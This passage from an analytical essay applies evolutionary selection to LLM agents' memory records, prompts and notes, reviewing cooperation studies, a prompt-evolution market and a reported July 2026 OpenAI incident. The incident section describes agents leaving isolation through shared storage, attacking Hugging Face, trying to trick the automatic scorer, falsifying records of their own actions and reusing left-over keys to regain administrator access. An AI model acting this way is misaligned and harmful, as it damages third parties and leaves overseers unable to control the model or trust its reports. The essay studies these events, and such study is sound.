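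$$s' = \frac{1}{2}\left(s + \frac{1.5s}{1.5s + (1-s)}\right)$$

After ten rounds it is about 87 per cent. Deleting the least-used records instead of random ones would speed up the change. Deleting them without adding new ones would be what Godfrey-Smith calls culling.

It also matters why the software retrieves one record more often than another. In a snowy January, agents will use records about snow more than records about strikes, and a store that favours used records will fill up with advice about snow. This selects records by topic and has no bearing on whether agents should ask before booking. Book-first records might also be retrieved more often only because they contain more of the words that customers use. The habit of not asking would then spread along with the wording, even though the habit itself gave the records no advantage. One could test this by rewriting the records so that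 both kinds used the same words apart from the advice itself, then checking whether book-first records still became more common.

An agent may also judge its own work. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, in the most widely used method of self-improvement, one language model both proposes changes and evaluates them. Records could then spread because the model rates their wording highly, even if they don't help customers.

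Mao and colleagues showed that unsafe skills can persist, but not that they displace safe ones. A test of displacement would need competing variants, a rule that copies some more than others, and a comparison group in which copying is random. Experiments on agents' strategies and instructions have come closer to this design.

### Strategies passed on over generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game. In each encounter, one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. All would prosper if they all gave freely, but each did better in the short run by keeping what it had. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own by modifying them, and joined the survivors in the next generation. The researchers ran this for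 ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Only the agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative on average. Those on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change. Even with Claude, cooperation rose substantially in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Small differences at the start may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure.

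It is hard to say how much of the change came from selection. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the discarded agents in six generations, which would belong to the first term of the Price equation. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These differences between new agents and survivors belong to the second term, and Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that they explained much of the result. The agents also knew the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive, so they could improve their strategies by reasoning about the game.

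Later studies differ in what they allow agents to pass on. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users copy one another's choice of model and its general direction. Each user compares results with a random peer and is more likely to copy the peer if the peer did better. Selection is weak enough that, with payoffs on a scale of 0 to 1, a user scoring 0 would copy a peer scoring 1 only about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. That is far longer than Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but the users copy a choice of agent, not anything an agent has learned in use.

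*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models' tendency to cooperate persisted under selection in simulated populations of 12 agents. It contrasts this with a study of hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group, and leaves open whether population size or selection method explains the difference. It is therefore not yet known whether selection generally makes language-model agents more or less cooperative.

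Agents can also adopt a rule together. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them, and the software broadcasts the winning norm to every agent. The vote selects among norms, but the broadcast changes all the agents at once, much as new weights would. The agents that proposed the winning norm don't become more numerous.

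### Selection without learning

The clearest demonstration of selection comes from an experiment in which the agents couldn't learn. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know they were in a market.

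Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for every token they produced. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge. The software removed bankrupt agents. To replace each one, it picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had a model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". A third condition had no money, and in each round the software removed two agents at random and copied others at random.

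| Average over ten runs | Fines for mistakes | Charges for tokens | Random copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers in the last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer in the first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer in the last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The random condition makes this much better evidence of selection than the earlier experiment. The model may have tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them, which would make agents more accurate even without selection. The rise to 67 per cent under random copying wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that part of the improvement in the first market came from rewriting. In the second market, selection pushed accuracy down to 10 per cent despite any such tendency. The random condition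 also shows that a lineage can become common by luck, since chance alone eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages.

Selection acted quickly. The ten runs with fines produced 386 agents, including 200 founders, so the software replaced about 19 agents per run, slightly less than one full turnover of the population. The ten runs with token charges had about 49 replacements each, or nearly two and a half turnovers. In eight of those ten, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

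The second market charged only for tokens, which favored agents that wrote less. Those agents also worked less carefully, so the market favored less accurate agents, though nobody intended this. The correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82. Prompts in that market came to include lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations. As in Levins and Lewontin's rat experiment, breeding for one trait changed another.

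Boudry could reasonably call both markets breeder scenarios, because the researchers wrote the rules. The second market was also odd, because most customers would stop paying a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks their work. Their result applies best to work that customers can't easily check, such as summaries of long documents they will never read.

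The experiment shows that selection among agents' instructions can change behaviour without learning, but it can't show what learning would add. A good way to test whether learning replaces selection or supplies it with variants would be to give the agents feedback and a memory, and pass the memory on with the prompt.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test passed on what they had learned, although no one had designed the test to study this. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared storage system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work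 at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

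On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours. This was transformational change, because agents that had been doing something else read about the attack and joined it. The attackers hadn't multiplied or outlasted the others, as they would have if selection had spread a harmful trait through the population.

Selection did not act on the running instances either. OpenAI's software started them, and no agent gained copies of itself by attacking. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended their runs, in which case the agents' conduct did not affect which of them survived. Some agents had agreed to experiments that risked ending their runs so that others could use the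 results. Selection among instances would normally work against such behaviour, but it could not do so here because the agents had no offspring.

The notes and conventions that agents left behind are better candidates for selection. In at least one case, notes were clearly inherited. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent them. The new agent called the founder its predecessor, built on the founder's work and later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

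Copying can be hard to tell from reinvention, as the agents' mailboxes show. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board to receive messages, but no one used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first. It told others how to use its mailbox, which had 12 entries by 11 July. Several hours later a third mailbox appeared, and within minutes another agent had looked at it and deliberately copied the pattern. The copy eventually collected 124 entries. One mailbox therefore went unused while others were used, and at least one agent copied the idea from another. But someone who counted only the mailboxes would have taken the second for a copy of the first.

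Reinvention was likely because about 95 per cent of the agents were instances of the same internal research model. Identical models facing the same obstacle will often find the same way round it. OpenAI's report on the incident describes agents leaving notes for one another during training as early as May. In one note, an agent asked others to upload a missing file. OpenAI replaced the storage system on 6 July, which erased the messages, and two days later agents had built a new board. The agent that founded the main board didn't know of any earlier one.

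The habit might also have survived in the weights. OpenAI says the research model was trained while the earlier board existed, and that the training was meant to make the model persistent and good at working with other agents. If using the board helped agents earn rewards during that training, the model could have learned to look for such channels. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, and Brennan and colleagues note that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired it.

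Records passed between groups of agents that never ran together. Near the end of the period, agents began to sign their messages so that others couldn't impersonate them. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group rediscovered the board and picked up signing from the earlier group. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. In this second case, a record stayed useful after a change of model, as Goyal and Ray had tested in the laboratory.

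The incident therefore meets the conditions of variation and heredity for notes, and some notes clearly spread further than others. But it doesn't establish that notes spread because of inherited differences in their content over a series of generations. A researcher could look for this in the surviving records, which include about 1.2 million board entries and some 1,300 transcripts of what agents read and did. The researcher could find agents that had read two competing conventions, see which one they adopted, and check whether the agents that learned from them made the same choice.

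OpenAI ended whatever lineages had begun. On 20 July it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It could do this because it ran every instance and owned the storage. It wouldn't have that control over notes stored on customers' machines.

### Computer viruses

Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest existing analogue to feral AI. A virus carries its own instructions for copying, so it spreads whether or not the computer's owner finds it useful. The July notes could not copy themselves and spread only when agents judged them useful or wanted to help other agents.

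Most computer viruses don't mutate, so new versions are usually written by programmers. Boudry points out that some viruses are built to change their own code to evade antivirus software. These changes lead to cumulative evolution only if later copies inherit the successful ones. If every copy scrambles its code afresh, a change that happens to evade detection is lost the next time the virus copies itself.

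| Condition | Computer viruses | Prompts in the token market | Notes in the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Met, mostly by programmers | Met, by a model that rewrites prompts | Met, by agents |
| Heredity | Met | Met | Met in the cases that investigators traced |
| Content affects how much a variant spreads | Met | Met, under rules that researchers set | Likely, but hard to separate from reinvention |
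| Selection builds up a trait over many generations | Possible for viruses that inherit their changes | Shown only over two or three turnovers | No evidence |

Notes have an advantage over viruses because their readers can improve them. An agent that receives a faulty technique can repair it before passing it on, whereas a virus copies its own faults. But when agents rewrite notes freely, the contents are inherited less reliably.

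Müller and colleagues warned that AI might be close to a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replies that dangerous replicators take a long time to evolve. He argues that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been adapting to spread among animals for an immense time, while people have domesticated AI throughout its history. This is a good reason to doubt that blind selection will soon produce a dangerous AI, but it is less reassuring about agents that can work out a technique and write it down. On 9 July, less than a day after the board began, one agent announced a way to falsify the record of its own actions, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified theirs. That was too little time for selection to have produced the technique, so at most it could have helped to spread it.
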